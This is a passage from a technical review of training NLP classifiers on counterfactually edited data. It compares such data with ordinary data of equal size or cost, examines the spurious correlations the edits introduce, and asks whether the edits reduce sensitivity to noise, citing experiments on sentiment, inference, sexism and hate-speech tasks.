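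However, those test questions came from the same generator as the training edits. On questions that experts edited by hand, both kinds of training lowered consistency, from 44.9% to 43.1% and 40.5%. Training on a mixture of edits raised it to 48.9%, although the mixture contained more edited questions.

### Why variety helps

The linear model assumes that every editor leaves the same features unchanged. If different editors change different features, robust features lose less of their association with the label. With equal numbers of originals and edited copies, a robust feature that changes in a fraction p of the edits keeps a fraction p of its original association with the label, while a spurious feature that never changes keeps none. Varied edits can therefore preserve many robust features, even if each edit changes only one.

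Joshi and He tested this by training RoBERTa on 1,400 SNLI texts, half of them edits, and testing it on MNLI. They began with insertions alone and added one type of edit at a time, keeping the total fixed. Accuracy rose as they added types, and with every type included, the classifier was more accurate than one trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Insertions had done the most harm, so part of the rise may come from having fewer of them rather than from more variety.

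Different editors may still overlook the same features. Two workers who revised the same film review usually changed different passages, which should help. But *CORE* (2022) warns that manual rewrites are prone to systematic omissions, and adding editors does not protect a feature that none of them thinks to change. Results from Fan and colleagues' film-review classifiers suggest that sentence structure may be such a feature. Minimal edits tend to change words and leave the structure alone. One positive sentence in their test data begins "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". The classifier trained on originals classified it as positive with 99% confidence, while the one trained with label edits narrowly classified it as negative. Fan and colleagues chose five such cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases do not show how common it is.

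### What the method needs

For training on label counterfactuals to give the ideal classifier, three things must be true:

1. The edits change only robust features.
2. The edits change all of the robust features.
3. The robust features have the same relation to the label in the new data.

An editor who changes a spurious feature instead of a robust one reverses the effect of the method. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) considers reviews that describe both smell and taste, where the classifier should judge only the smell. If the editor flips the opinion of the taste instead, the same opinion of the smell appears with both labels, while the opinion of the taste still matches the label, so the classifier learns the spurious feature and discards the robust one. Replacing the passage about taste with a negative remark about smell is less harmful, even though the review then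 contradicts itself, because it adds noise without teaching the classifier to rely on taste.

Many edits fall between these extremes, because a word may matter only in some contexts. Editors often make a sexist post harmless by changing its gendered words, but mentioning women is not in itself sexist. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested classifiers on posts that contained gendered words and came from a new source. Adding edited posts to BERT's training data raised the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flagged from 16% to 37%. It also lowered the share of sexist posts that it missed from 64% to 33%, so the classifier flagged more posts of both kinds. For hate speech, edits to identity terms alone produced many false alarms, and mixing them with other types of edit reduced these without lowering the F1 score.

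Edits can't change every robust feature if each word counts as a feature. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) study when a set of edited texts, without the originals, has no associations between single words and labels. Under strong independence assumptions, they prove that this happens only if the original texts had no such associations, every edit changes every feature, or the edits change the label half the time for each feature. Changing every feature would mean adding every missing word to every text, so they recommend edits that change the label about half the time. Expert edits of IMDb reviews always changed the label, and words were about as strongly associated with labels in the edited reviews as in the originals. Combining the originals with the edits removes these associations for unedited words, because the opposite associations in the two sets cancel.

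Gardner and colleagues also dispute what counts as robust. They regard any association between a single word and a label as spurious, even for "amazing", because a competent reader would check for negation or sarcasm before relying on the word. On that view, a classifier loses nothing legitimate when an unedited opinion word stops predicting the label by itself. But it loses a useful cue if the aim is to predict the sentiment of ordinary reviews, where "amazing" usually means praise.

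Perfect edits do not guarantee that the robust features will carry over to a new domain. Kaushik and colleagues point out that "excellent" and "awful" express the same opinions about consumer products as about films. But Turney observes in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* that "unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot and a complaint about a car's steering. An editor making a film review negative would be right to change "unpredictable" to "predictable", but what the classifier learned from that edit would be correct only for films. Partial edits increase this risk because they concentrate weight on the features that the editors changed. In the example with a = 0.25, the weight of the edited feature rose from 0.17 to 0.40, and no other feature remained to correct it if its meaning changed.

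## Label counterfactuals compared with the same amount of ordinary data

Label edits take time and money that could be spent collecting more ordinary texts. A classifier trained on 1,700 originals and 1,700 edits usually beats one trained on the originals alone, but adding 1,700 ordinary texts would usually help too. To find out whether edits are worth collecting, researchers have to compare them with the same number of extra ordinary texts, or with as many as the same money would buy.

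Comparing added edits with no added data makes sense only when no more ordinary texts are available, as with a rare disease or a language with few written sources. A comparison at equal size shows whether an edit improves a classifier more than a new text does, while one at equal cost shows which of them a developer with a fixed budget should buy. The results can differ because film reviews with star ratings are almost free, while the edits that Kaushik and colleagues commissioned cost about $0.94 each. The edits' gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp came from a comparison at equal size, and a comparison at equal cost would have favored the edits much less.

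### Yes-or-no questions

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, made cost a variable in their experiment. They asked crowd workers to reverse the answers to BoolQ questions by adding or removing no more than four words. For instance, changing a question from whether there will be a season 4 of *Da Vinci's Demons* to whether there was a season 3 changes the answer from no to yes. Other workers then answered the edited questions, and the researchers removed those on which the workers disagreed. This process expanded about 4,000 seed questions into a set of 17,000.

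If a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs r units, a seed and its c − 1 edits together cost 1 + (c − 1)r. A budget of b units therefore pays for

b / (1 + (c − 1)r)

groups of c questions. With a budget of 1,500 and groups of four, the developer gets:

| Cost of an edit, r | Seeds | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|
| No edits bought | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 536 | 2,143 |
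| 1/3 | 750 | 3,000 |

Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on sets like these. When edits cost as much as new questions, so that the sets were the same size, the number of edits per seed made no difference on two of the three test sets. When edits cost at most 0.6 times as much as new questions, the sets with edits gave better results. The paper reports the gain at 0.6 inconsistently, as 3–5% in one place and as 9% on expert-edited questions in another. When edits cost a third as much as new questions, the gain was about 10% on expert-edited questions and 5% on questions from another dataset, MultiRC. At that price, the set with edits is also about twice as large, so the advantage comes from having more questions rather than from each edit being more useful than a new question.

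The result therefore depends on how much edits cost. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 for each edited question. They did not know what BoolQ's questions had cost, so they assumed $0.60 each. Huang and colleagues cite later work on inference data and assume that workers take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one. If so, r is close to 1 and editing saves almost no money.

The appendix to *More Bang for Your Buck* also compares the full BoolQ training set with a training set of seeds and edits that is about the same size. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in per cent:

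| Test questions | Ordinary training set | Seeds and edits | Both sets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 86.1 | 78.6 | 85.5 |
| Seeds and crowd workers' edits | 68.7 | 78.4 | 81.1 |
| Experts' edits | 71.1 | 69.3 | 76.4 |

Training on edits raised accuracy by almost 10 points on questions produced by the same process, but not on edits by experts. The difference there was only about six questions out of 339, so it is best treated as a tie. These results support the earlier suspicion that a classifier partly learns how a particular group of workers edits. Combining the two training sets worked well on all three tests, but it also doubled the amount of training data.

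### Natural language inference

Huang and colleagues ran the equal-size comparison on the inference pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. They trained RoBERTa on three sets:

- 8,300 pairs, made up of 1,700 seeds and their edits
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, drawn at random five times
- the 1,700 seeds alone

They trained 20 classifiers on each set, with different settings, and compared the median scores on 20,000 MNLI pairs. These pairs came from ten sources, including some unlike the image captions that SNLI's premises come from. Classifiers trained with the edits scored higher than those trained on the seeds alone, but no higher than those trained with the same number of ordinary pairs. Without the ordinary pairs for comparison, this result would have counted as a success for the edits.

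To see why, Huang and colleagues counted the distinct sequences of words in each set:

| Length of sequence | Ordinary pairs | Seeds and edits | Seeds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| 2 words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| 3 words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| 4 words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

The augmented set has about 70% as many distinct sequences of two to four words as the ordinary set. Adding the edits to the seeds roughly doubled the number of distinct four-word sequences, while adding the same number of ordinary pairs would have nearly tripled it. A minimal edit repeats most of its seed by design, so it contains less new language than a new pair. Huang and colleagues suggest that the edits helped because they added some variety, but did not test this by changing variety alone.

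### How the gain depends on the amount of data and the model

Joshi and He trained classifiers on increasingly large samples of the same inference data and tested them on MNLI. Sets with edits did better than ordinary sets of the same size up to about 2,000 examples, but beyond that the ordinary sets caught up and then overtook them. This explains why Joshi and He found an advantage for varied edits with 1,400 examples, while Huang and colleagues found none with 8,300.

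On BoolQ, the edits never had a clear advantage. With about 1,000 examples, they did about as well as ordinary questions on MultiRC, and adding more edits made the classifier worse. Joshi and He suspect that the classifier overfitted to the few kinds of edit in the data. They explain the results on both tasks by arguing that more ordinary texts keep adding new robust features, while more edits mostly repeat the same kinds of change.

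The choice of model also mattered. With training sets of equal size, accuracy on MNLI was:

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Seeds and edits |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 70.0% |

BERT's gain of half a point is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the edits probably made no difference to it. RoBERTa's loss of 3.8 points is much larger than that variation. RoBERTa learned from more text before fine-tuning, and Joshi and He suggest that it can already learn robust features from the few ordinary examples that show them. That is plausible, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa raised accuracy by about 10 points or more with either training set, which is a larger effect than the edits had.

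### How edits add a spurious correlation

Combining originals with their edited copies removes the association between the label and whatever the editors leave unchanged. But a word that editors insert appears in the edited copy and not in the original, so it always accompanies the new label. This association cancels out only if editors insert the word equally often when changing labels in the other direction.

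Editors add negation mostly to turn hypotheses into contradictions. Suppose that 100 original hypotheses contain "not" and 60 of them are contradictions. If editors then write 100 contradictions and 20 other hypotheses that contain "not", the share of contradictions among hypotheses with "not" rises from 60% to 73%. In the real data, Joshi and He found that contradiction was already the most common label for original hypotheses with a negation word, and that it was even more common among the edited ones.

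Both groups of researchers found that training on the edits harmed classifiers on a test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the right answer. In Joshi and He's experiment, accuracy on this test was 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs and 49.6% after training on the same total number of seeds and edits. Huang and colleagues found that classifiers trained with the edits did worse on this test than those trained with ordinary pairs or on the 1,700 seeds alone, so the edits did harm even as additional data. On most of their other diagnostic tests, such as those for antonyms, numbers and spelling errors, the edits and the ordinary pairs gave similar results.

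The added phrase is artificial, so Joshi and He also tested real MNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain a negation word but do not contradict the premise. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Pairs in which almost all of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise are usually labeled entailment, and they found that the edits had strengthened this correlation too. The effect on accuracy is unclear, because classifiers trained on either set scored below 10% on a test designed to expose this shortcut.

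Changing only the premise avoids the problem with negation in hypotheses. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, looked for two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses that strongly predicted the label. "Nobody is" appeared 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. A language model then rewrote the premises to make a different label true and left the hypotheses unchanged, so that each phrase appeared equally often with two labels. After further training on these examples mixed with ordinary ones, a small classifier labelled both the original and the rewritten example correctly 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell by only a percentage point, to 88.4%.

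However, the same process produced the training and test edits, and the experiment had no control that added the same number of ordinary pairs. Editing premises could also replace old clues with new ones. In one example, the language model added the word "alone" to a premise to make it contradict its hypothesis. If it did this often, "alone" would become a clue to the contradiction label.

### Sexism and hate speech

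Label edits have had better results on social media posts. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) kept each training set the same size by replacing some original texts with edits. They replaced half of the texts for sentiment and hate speech. For sexism, they had only harmless edits of sexist posts, which made up a quarter of the training set.

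The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. In each cell, the first number is for training on originals only and the second is for training on originals and edits:

| Task | Simple classifier, same source | Simple classifier, new source | BERT, same source | BERT, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.86 → 0.81 | 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
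| Sexism | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.56 → 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.92 → 0.72 | 0.49 → 0.57 | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.66 |

The edits lowered every score on familiar data and raised every score on new data. BERT gained less than the simple classifier on sentiment and hate speech, as Joshi and He's explanation would predict, but twice as much on sexism.

The simple classifier's weights help explain the gains. When it was trained on originals, its most important features included "script" for sentiment and "football" for sexism. When it was trained with edits, affect words ranked higher for sentiment, gendered words for sexism and slurs for hate speech. Sen and colleagues count all of these as core, or robust, features, which is reasonable for "happy" in a review but not for gendered words in a post.

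In the sexism data, 79% of the edits changed a gendered word. One editor made "Females should not commentate on sport" harmless by replacing "Females" with "AI". Edits like this added harmless posts without gendered words and took the place of ordinary harmless posts, some of which presumably mentioned women. Both effects make a gendered word look like better evidence of sexism than it is.

In their 2022 follow-up, where edits made BERT flag more harmless posts containing gendered words, Sen and colleagues also tested hate speech classifiers on posts that mention identity groups. They repeated both tests on HateCheck, a set of short test cases that includes harmless uses of identity terms. The table gives BERT's errors before and after edits replaced some of the training texts. The last column averages its accuracy on harmful and harmless posts, so a classifier cannot improve it just by flagging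 more posts of both kinds:

| Test posts | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, new posts | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% | 60.0% → 65.0% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% | 55.5% → 55.0% |
| Hate speech, new posts | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% | 60.0% → 66.5% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% | 70.5% → 89.5% |

On the sexism cases in HateCheck, the edits made the classifier flag more posts without making it any better at telling sexist posts from harmless ones. On new posts, it got better at telling them apart, but the harmless posts it wrongly flagged might include people's reports of abuse they suffered. The last row is the exception, where both kinds of error fell sharply. Sen and colleagues found that the posts only the classifier trained with edits got right included expressions of affection for minorities, such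 as "I absolutely adore Muslims". More than half of the hate speech edits had changed emotional words, so the training data included examples where the label depended on the sentiment toward a group as well as the group's name.

### Why sentiment and inference may differ

Incomplete edits may partly explain why label edits help sentiment classifiers more than inference classifiers at equal dataset size. The words editors insert are probably another reason. To make a review positive, they add words such as "great", which usually mean the same thing in reviews of other products. An inference label describes the relation between two sentences, so no word in the hypothesis can determine it alone. A classifier that learns to treat an inserted "not" as a sign of contradiction has therefore learned a shortcut.

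Augmentation also reduces variety more in the inference data than in the film reviews. Half of the texts in the augmented review set are independent originals, compared with only a fifth of the inference pairs, because each inference seed has four edits. An ordinary dataset of the same size therefore has twice as many independent examples for reviews and five times as many for inference. None of these experiments gave the two tasks the same number of edits per seed, so they cannot show how much of the difference comes from the tasks themselves.

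### Large language models

Little research has tested whether the older pattern holds for large language models used as classifiers. A small language model has shown the small-sample gain when the counterfactual and ordinary datasets were the same size, but only on test data from the same source as the training data. No equal-size comparison appears to exist for a fine-tuned or prompted large model classifying texts from new sources.

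The closest experiment is by Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*. Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the predictions of a larger "teacher". Their student was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They trained it either on k originals or on k/2 originals and one edit of each. GPT-4o wrote the edits, and the researchers kept those that changed the teacher's prediction. The table gives accuracy in per cent on Yelp reviews and on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical:

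| Training texts, k | Yelp, originals | Yelp, half edits | CoLA, originals | CoLA, half edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68.4 | 74.5 | 68.1 | 68.3 |
| 64 | 86.1 | 88.6 | 65.4 | 71.1 |
| 128 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 67.6 | 73.6 |
| 512 | 92.0 | 91.6 | 73.2 | 75.7 |

On Yelp, the advantage disappeared by 128 texts. A student based on DeBERTa, a model similar to BERT, showed the same trend on most datasets. On film reviews, for example, edits raised its accuracy from 71.4% to 83.5% with 8 texts but lowered it from 91.7% to 91.3% with 512. This resembles Joshi and He's result, although the gain ended with fewer texts. On CoLA, edits still helped with 512 texts.

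Hamman and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an edit could be worth more than a new text. In logistic regression, the information that a text x provides about the classifier's weights is proportional to

p(1 − p) · x xᵀ

where p is the probability of the positive label. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.02 when p is 0.98. A text near the boundary between two labels can therefore be worth about 13 times as much as an obvious one. The argument assumes that edits lie near the boundary, which many do not. Their own example changes "I loved the movie" to "I hated the movie", and the second sentence is as clear as the first.

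The students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities as well as the labels. When Hamman and colleagues removed those probabilities, the edits still helped, but by much less. The teacher had also learned from the full training set, so the results don't show what a developer could achieve with only a few labelled texts.

Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *COFFEQA*, used a similar design for models that write answers to questions about a passage, and tested them on new sources. With 16 to 256 training examples, edits raised the average word overlap with the right answers from 57.1 to 57.8 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. With only 16 examples, they lowered it from 58.9 to 58.1. The comparison was also biased towards the edits, because the set without edits consisted of the k examples the teacher was least certain about, and Kehelella and Dutta had found that such examples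 make distillation worse. The gain is so small that it might have disappeared in a comparison with a random sample of ordinary questions.

Other recent experiments, including those in *Macro* and the *iFlip* experiment by Wang and colleagues, lack a control trained on the same amount of ordinary data. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* also lacks one, but its drop in performance on English inference pairs is more informative than a gain would be, because it occurred despite the additional data. However, language models both wrote and labeled those edits, so wrong labels could have caused the drop.

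Edits can also serve as examples in a prompt, without any training. *Comparable Demonstrations are Important in In-Context Learning* (2023) reports that pairs of texts with opposite labels and minimal differences improved language models' answers, especially on out-of-distribution data. Such a prompt contains only a few examples, and label edits have also done best in training when there were few examples. However, people had to write the pairs by hand, so the effort each edit takes again affects whether the method is worthwhile.

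## Whether counterfactual training reduces sensitivity to noise

In their survey, Feder and colleagues write that training on label counterfactuals can reduce noise sensitivity as well as improve out-of-distribution accuracy. The claim is hard to assess because researchers use "noise" for three different things:

- Reliance on irrelevant words. A film-review classifier is sensitive in this sense if its prediction changes when "horror" becomes "romance".
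- Loss of accuracy on corrupted test texts. Typing errors and random substitutions can hit any word, including "great" and "awful".
- The effect of corrupting the training texts. Researchers replace some of the training words at random, then test the classifier on clean texts.

A classifier can handle one kind of noise well and another badly. For example, a classifier that relies only on the word "awful" is unaffected by irrelevant words, but a single typo in "awful" can reverse its prediction.

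### What the cited papers measured

Feder and colleagues cite three papers for their claim, none of which tests classifiers on corrupted texts. In the first, Kaushik and colleagues found that genre terms and other irrelevant words lost their weight in an SVM trained on film reviews and their revisions. For a linear classifier, this is direct evidence about the first kind of noise, because changing a word with almost no weight barely changes the score. For BERT they reported only accuracy, which does not show how strongly the classifier reacts to any particular word.

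The second paper, also by Kaushik and colleagues, corrupts training texts, but the classifiers in that experiment learned from original reviews without any label counterfactuals. The third paper, *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020), uses artificial number sequences and adds no noise. The cited evidence therefore supports the claim only if "noise" means irrelevant words.

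### Why a noisy robust feature makes a spurious one useful

The second paper begins with a theoretical question, which is why a classifier would use a spurious feature when a robust one is available. In the model that Kaushik and colleagues use to answer it, a common cause z affects a robust feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂, but only the robust feature affects the label y:

x₁ = bz + u₁

x₂ = cz + u₂

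y = ax₁ + u₃

The u terms are independent random variation. For film reviews, z might be the studio, x₁ how favourable the reviewer's opinion is, and x₂ the genre. If one studio makes mostly bad horror films, genre will correlate with opinion, even though the label depends only on opinion.

Least squares gives the robust feature the weight

β₁ = [Var(x₂)·Cov(x₁, y) − Cov(x₁, x₂)·Cov(x₂, y)] / [Var(x₁)·Var(x₂) − Cov(x₁, x₂)²]

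and the formula for β₂ is the same with x₁ and x₂ exchanged. Suppose that a, b and c are all 1 and that z and every u term have variance 1. Both features then have variance 2, their covariance is 1, and their covariances with the label are 2 and 1. The weights are β₁ = (4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 1 and β₂ = (2 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 0. Genre correlates with the label, but it gets no weight because it adds nothing to what the opinion already shows.

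Now suppose that training uses only a noisy measurement of x₁, with random error of variance s. The error raises the variance of x₁ to 2 + s and leaves the covariances unchanged, so the weights become

β₁ = 3/(3 + 2s) and β₂ = s/(3 + 2s)

Genre is now useful because it gives a second clue to the opinion behind the noisy measurement. As the error grows, β₁ falls towards 0 and β₂ rises towards 0.5.

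| Training data | Weight on robust feature | Weight on spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement error | 1.00 | 0 |
| Error of variance 1 on the robust feature | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Error of variance 3 on the robust feature | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Error of variance 3 on both features | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Error of variance 3 on the robust feature, after an intervention | 0.40 | 0 |

The intervention in the last row sets x₁ to values independent of z. This removes the correlation between x₁ and x₂, so x₂ no longer carries information about the label and gets no weight, however large the measurement error. Kaushik and colleagues compare label edits to such an intervention because the edits also change the opinion without changing the genre.

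They also consider the case where the label causes the text, in which the spurious feature gets some weight even without measurement error. With every coefficient and variance again set to 1, the robust feature has a weight of 0.63 and the spurious feature 0.13. Adding measurement error with variance 3 to the robust feature lowers its weight to 0.29 and raises the spurious feature's to 0.24. Changing the label while holding everything else constant again removes the association between the spurious feature and the label.

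Kaushik and colleagues argue that neural networks trained on limited data learn imperfect representations of what a text means, and that this has an effect similar to measurement error, which text does not literally contain. They call the analysis speculative.

The model has a consequence for corrupted test texts that they do not discuss. With a training error of variance 1, the weights are 0.60 and 0.20 before the intervention and 0.67 and 0 after it. The table shows how much variance is added to each predictor's score when extra random error of variance 1 hits the features at test time:

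| Where the extra error falls | Without the intervention | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature | 0.04 | 0 |
| Robust feature | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Both features | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The intervention makes the predictor immune to noise in the spurious feature but more sensitive to noise in the robust one. When both features are noisy, the net effect depends on the training data. With a training error of variance 3, for example, the figures in the last row would be 0.22 and 0.16, and the intervention would help. Lower reliance on irrelevant words therefore does not guarantee better accuracy on corrupted texts.

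### Replacing training words at random

The model predicts that noise on the robust features in the training data should make a classifier rely more on spurious ones and do worse on new sources. Noise on the spurious features should do the opposite. Kaushik and colleagues tested this on 1,700 original film reviews. They treated the words that editors had changed as the robust features and all the other words as the spurious ones. They replaced a growing share of one group or the other with random words from the vocabulary and trained classifiers on the result. The table gives accuracy in per cent when they replaced none or all of the words in a group:

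| Training reviews | SVM, IMDb | SVM, revisions | SVM, Yelp | BERT, IMDb | BERT, revisions | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.8 | 51.8 | 79.9 | 87.4 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| Edited words replaced | 76.7 | 17.1 | 51.5 | 69.0 | 31.8 | 52.3 |
| Other words replaced | 78.0 | 74.3 | 81.4 | 71.3 | 81.0 | 70.1 |

Noise on the edited words lowered the SVM's accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb and by 28.4 on Yelp, to near chance. (The Yelp loss is 28.7 in the paper's text.) Noise on all the other words lowered accuracy by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp, 3.7 on Amazon and 3.9 on Twitter. These gains are striking because the other words make up most of each review. With only half of them replaced, accuracy on Yelp was even higher, at 84.1%.

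The scores on revised reviews are stronger evidence for the same conclusion. After training with noise in place of the edited words, the SVM gave 83% of the revised reviews the label they had before revision, so it was relying almost entirely on words that the editors had not changed.

The IMDb scores are less reliable than the others. At every noise level, the SVM's score on IMDb is a multiple of 1/245, which suggests a single run on the 245 reviews set aside for tuning. If so, the 11-point and 10-point losses differ by only three reviews. An SVM trained with the edited passages deleted scored 76.7% on ordinary reviews here but 57.8% in the first paper, and this difference is unexplained.

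BERT's results only partly match the prediction. Noise on the edited words lowered its accuracy by 18.4 points on IMDb and 31.4 on Yelp, while noise on the unedited words lowered it by 16.1 and 13.6. The edited words mattered more than the unedited ones on Yelp, as predicted, but corrupting all the unedited words lowered accuracy instead of raising it. One likely reason is that BERT uses word order and learned from ordinary prose, so it learns poorly from a few opinion words scattered through random text. Replacing only a tenth of the unedited words raised its accuracy on Yelp to 85.4%.

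Kaushik and colleagues repeated the experiment with words chosen by two automatic measures of influence on a classifier, attention and saliency, and the pattern disappeared. Replacing all the words that saliency had picked out for BERT lowered accuracy on Yelp by only a point, while replacing the rest lowered it to 53.1%. They conclude that human editors identify something these measures miss.

The evidence is weaker for a second set of film reviews, in which annotators highlighted the words that supported each label but did not edit them. Noise on the highlighted words lowered the SVM's score on Yelp by 16.9 points, but noise on the other words lowered it by nearly as much, 14.6 points. For Longformer, a relative of BERT designed for long texts, the drops were 26.4 and 3.9 points.

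### The selection problem in natural language inference

For natural language inference, Kaushik and colleagues used SNLI pairs in which annotators had marked the words relevant to the label. Many pairs had only one or two marked words, too few to corrupt gradually, so they kept only pairs with at least ten. No neutral pair had that many, so the classifier only had to choose between entailment and contradiction.

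This selection biased the comparison. Many of the remaining pairs had far more marked words than unmarked ones, so replacing all the marked words destroyed more of the text. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge this, and in an appendix they repeat the experiment on pairs in which the two counts differ by no more than 30%. The table gives the number of points that BERT lost with all the words in a group replaced. MNLI has two test sets, so it has two figures in each cell:

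| Test pairs | Marked words, first selection | Other words, first selection | Marked words, similar counts | Other words, similar counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 19.7 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 15.1 |
| Revised premises | 21.3 | 2.3 | 15.4 | 4.4 |
| Revised hypotheses | 31.5 | 5.5 | 17.4 | 8.4 |
| MNLI | 22.3, 25.4 | 4.8, 5.1 | 19.5, 21.7 | 12.2, 15.0 |

When the counts of marked and unmarked words are similar, the marked words still matter more, but on MNLI the difference shrinks from about 19 points to 7. Corrupting the unmarked words improved the SVM's accuracy on Yelp but never improved accuracy on MNLI, perhaps because the unmarked words in an inference pair still help to show how the two sentences relate.

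Both experiments test whether people can identify the words that determine the label, and for film reviews they mostly can. They do not test whether training on label edits makes a classifier less sensitive to noise, since none of the classifiers were trained on edited texts. To test this, researchers would have to train one classifier on originals and another on an equally large mix of originals and edits, then test both on corrupted reviews. They would also have to corrupt the opinion words and the other words separately, because the linear model predicts opposite effects for the two.

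### Unlearning one feature without learning another

Even if the edits were perfect, a classifier might stop using a spurious feature without learning the robust one. Jha and colleagues tested this with generated sequences of ten numbers, in which the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. In the hardest version of the task, the robust feature was two identical numbers next to each other, anywhere in the sequence. The label was 1 if the robust feature was present and 0 otherwise.

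They started with 200,000 training sequences, half with both features and half with neither, so looking for a 2 was enough to get every label right. They then added up to 100,000 counterexamples of each of two kinds, which contained one feature without the other. Label edits of perfect quality would produce the same two kinds, as these shortened examples show:

| Features present | Example | Label | Corresponding text |
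|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 12 2 2 4 | 1 | Seed example |
| Neither | 11 12 5 9 4 | 0 | Seed example |
| Spurious only | 11 12 2 9 4 | 0 | Edit that removes the robust feature |
| Robust only | 11 12 9 9 4 | 1 | Edit that adds the robust feature |

Jha and colleagues trained 1,191 small neural networks on different mixtures of examples, using four robust features. The test sequences used numbers that had not appeared in training, so a network could not succeed by memorising particular pairs. Across all networks, adding spurious-only examples improved accuracy on test sequences of the same kind (regression coefficient 0.37) but had no significant effect on robust-only sequences (0.03).

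Adding counterexamples also sometimes lowered accuracy before improving it. With up to about 2,000 robust-only examples, or 1% of the training data, the networks answered 1 more often when there was no 2. This improved their accuracy on robust-only sequences, but accuracy on sequences with neither feature stayed flat or fell. The networks were still relying on the number 2, but with a different rule. Accuracy on all four kinds of sequence rose together only when there were more counterexamples. Such a rise requires using the robust feature.

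Whether the networks learned to use the robust feature depended heavily on its difficulty. When the feature was the presence of the number 1, they learned to use it even with 10,000 sequences containing both features for every spurious-only one. When it was a pair of identical neighbours, equal numbers of the two kinds of sequence were not enough. The networks stopped relying on the spurious feature, the number 2, but did not reliably use the pair unless the training data also contained many robust-only examples.

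Such a network would pass a noise test that altered only the spurious feature, since its predictions no longer depend on that feature, but it would still get many labels wrong. Jha and colleagues warn that testing only on the targeted weakness is likely to overstate the benefit of augmentation.

These results are less discouraging for the film reviews than they may seem, because editors there changed labels in both directions, which supplies both kinds of counterexample, and the edits made up half of the training set instead of 1%. The danger is greater for data with edits in only one direction, such as the sexism data that Sen and colleagues used, where editors made sexist posts harmless but never made harmless posts sexist. The networks were also small and had no pretraining. A language model that already represents negation or sarcasm may learn the robust feature more easily, but the experiment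 did not test that.

### Tests on corrupted texts

Huang and colleagues came closest to testing sensitivity to noise directly. They tested RoBERTa on diagnostic sets that included one of inference pairs with spelling errors. That set comes from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), which creates the errors by random perturbation and classes the set as a noise test. It classes the negation test, on which the counterfactual edits hurt performance, as a distraction test because that test adds irrelevant material without damaging the original words.

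Huang and colleagues reported that the edits had no advantage over the same number of ordinary pairs on the misspelled text, so this test does not support the idea that label edits protect against corruption. The test covers only one model, one task and one kind of corruption.

There was little reason to expect an advantage, because editors who change labels do not set out to add spelling errors. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019), even training on misspelled pairs did not significantly improve two older inference models' performance on this spelling test. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) describes better results from adding common spelling mistakes to classifiers' training data. It also describes translation experiments in which training on noise mostly protected models against similar noise.

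*Adv-BERT* (2020) reports that typing errors in informative words affect BERT more than errors in other words, and gives examples in which changing one character of such a word makes a BERT-based classifier misjudge a sentence's sentiment. The linear model predicts that label edits will make classifiers more sensitive to typing errors in opinion words, because the edits concentrate weight on the words that determine the label.

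No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used corrupted texts to test classifiers trained on label edits. Recent papers that report gains in "robustness" usually mean something other than resistance to noise. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a rise in robustness from 62.8% to 74.6%, measured as accuracy on counterfactual test pairs. Those pairs contain meaningful edits, so they don't test whether a classifier ignores meaningless ones. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* uses "noise" for nonsensical edits that a faulty program adds to the training set, which is closer to the third meaning.

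A comparison by Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, also bears on the third meaning. They trained RoBERTa-large on film reviews with several kinds of augmentation, including the human label edits and a simple method that replaces words with synonyms and inserts, deletes or swaps words. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

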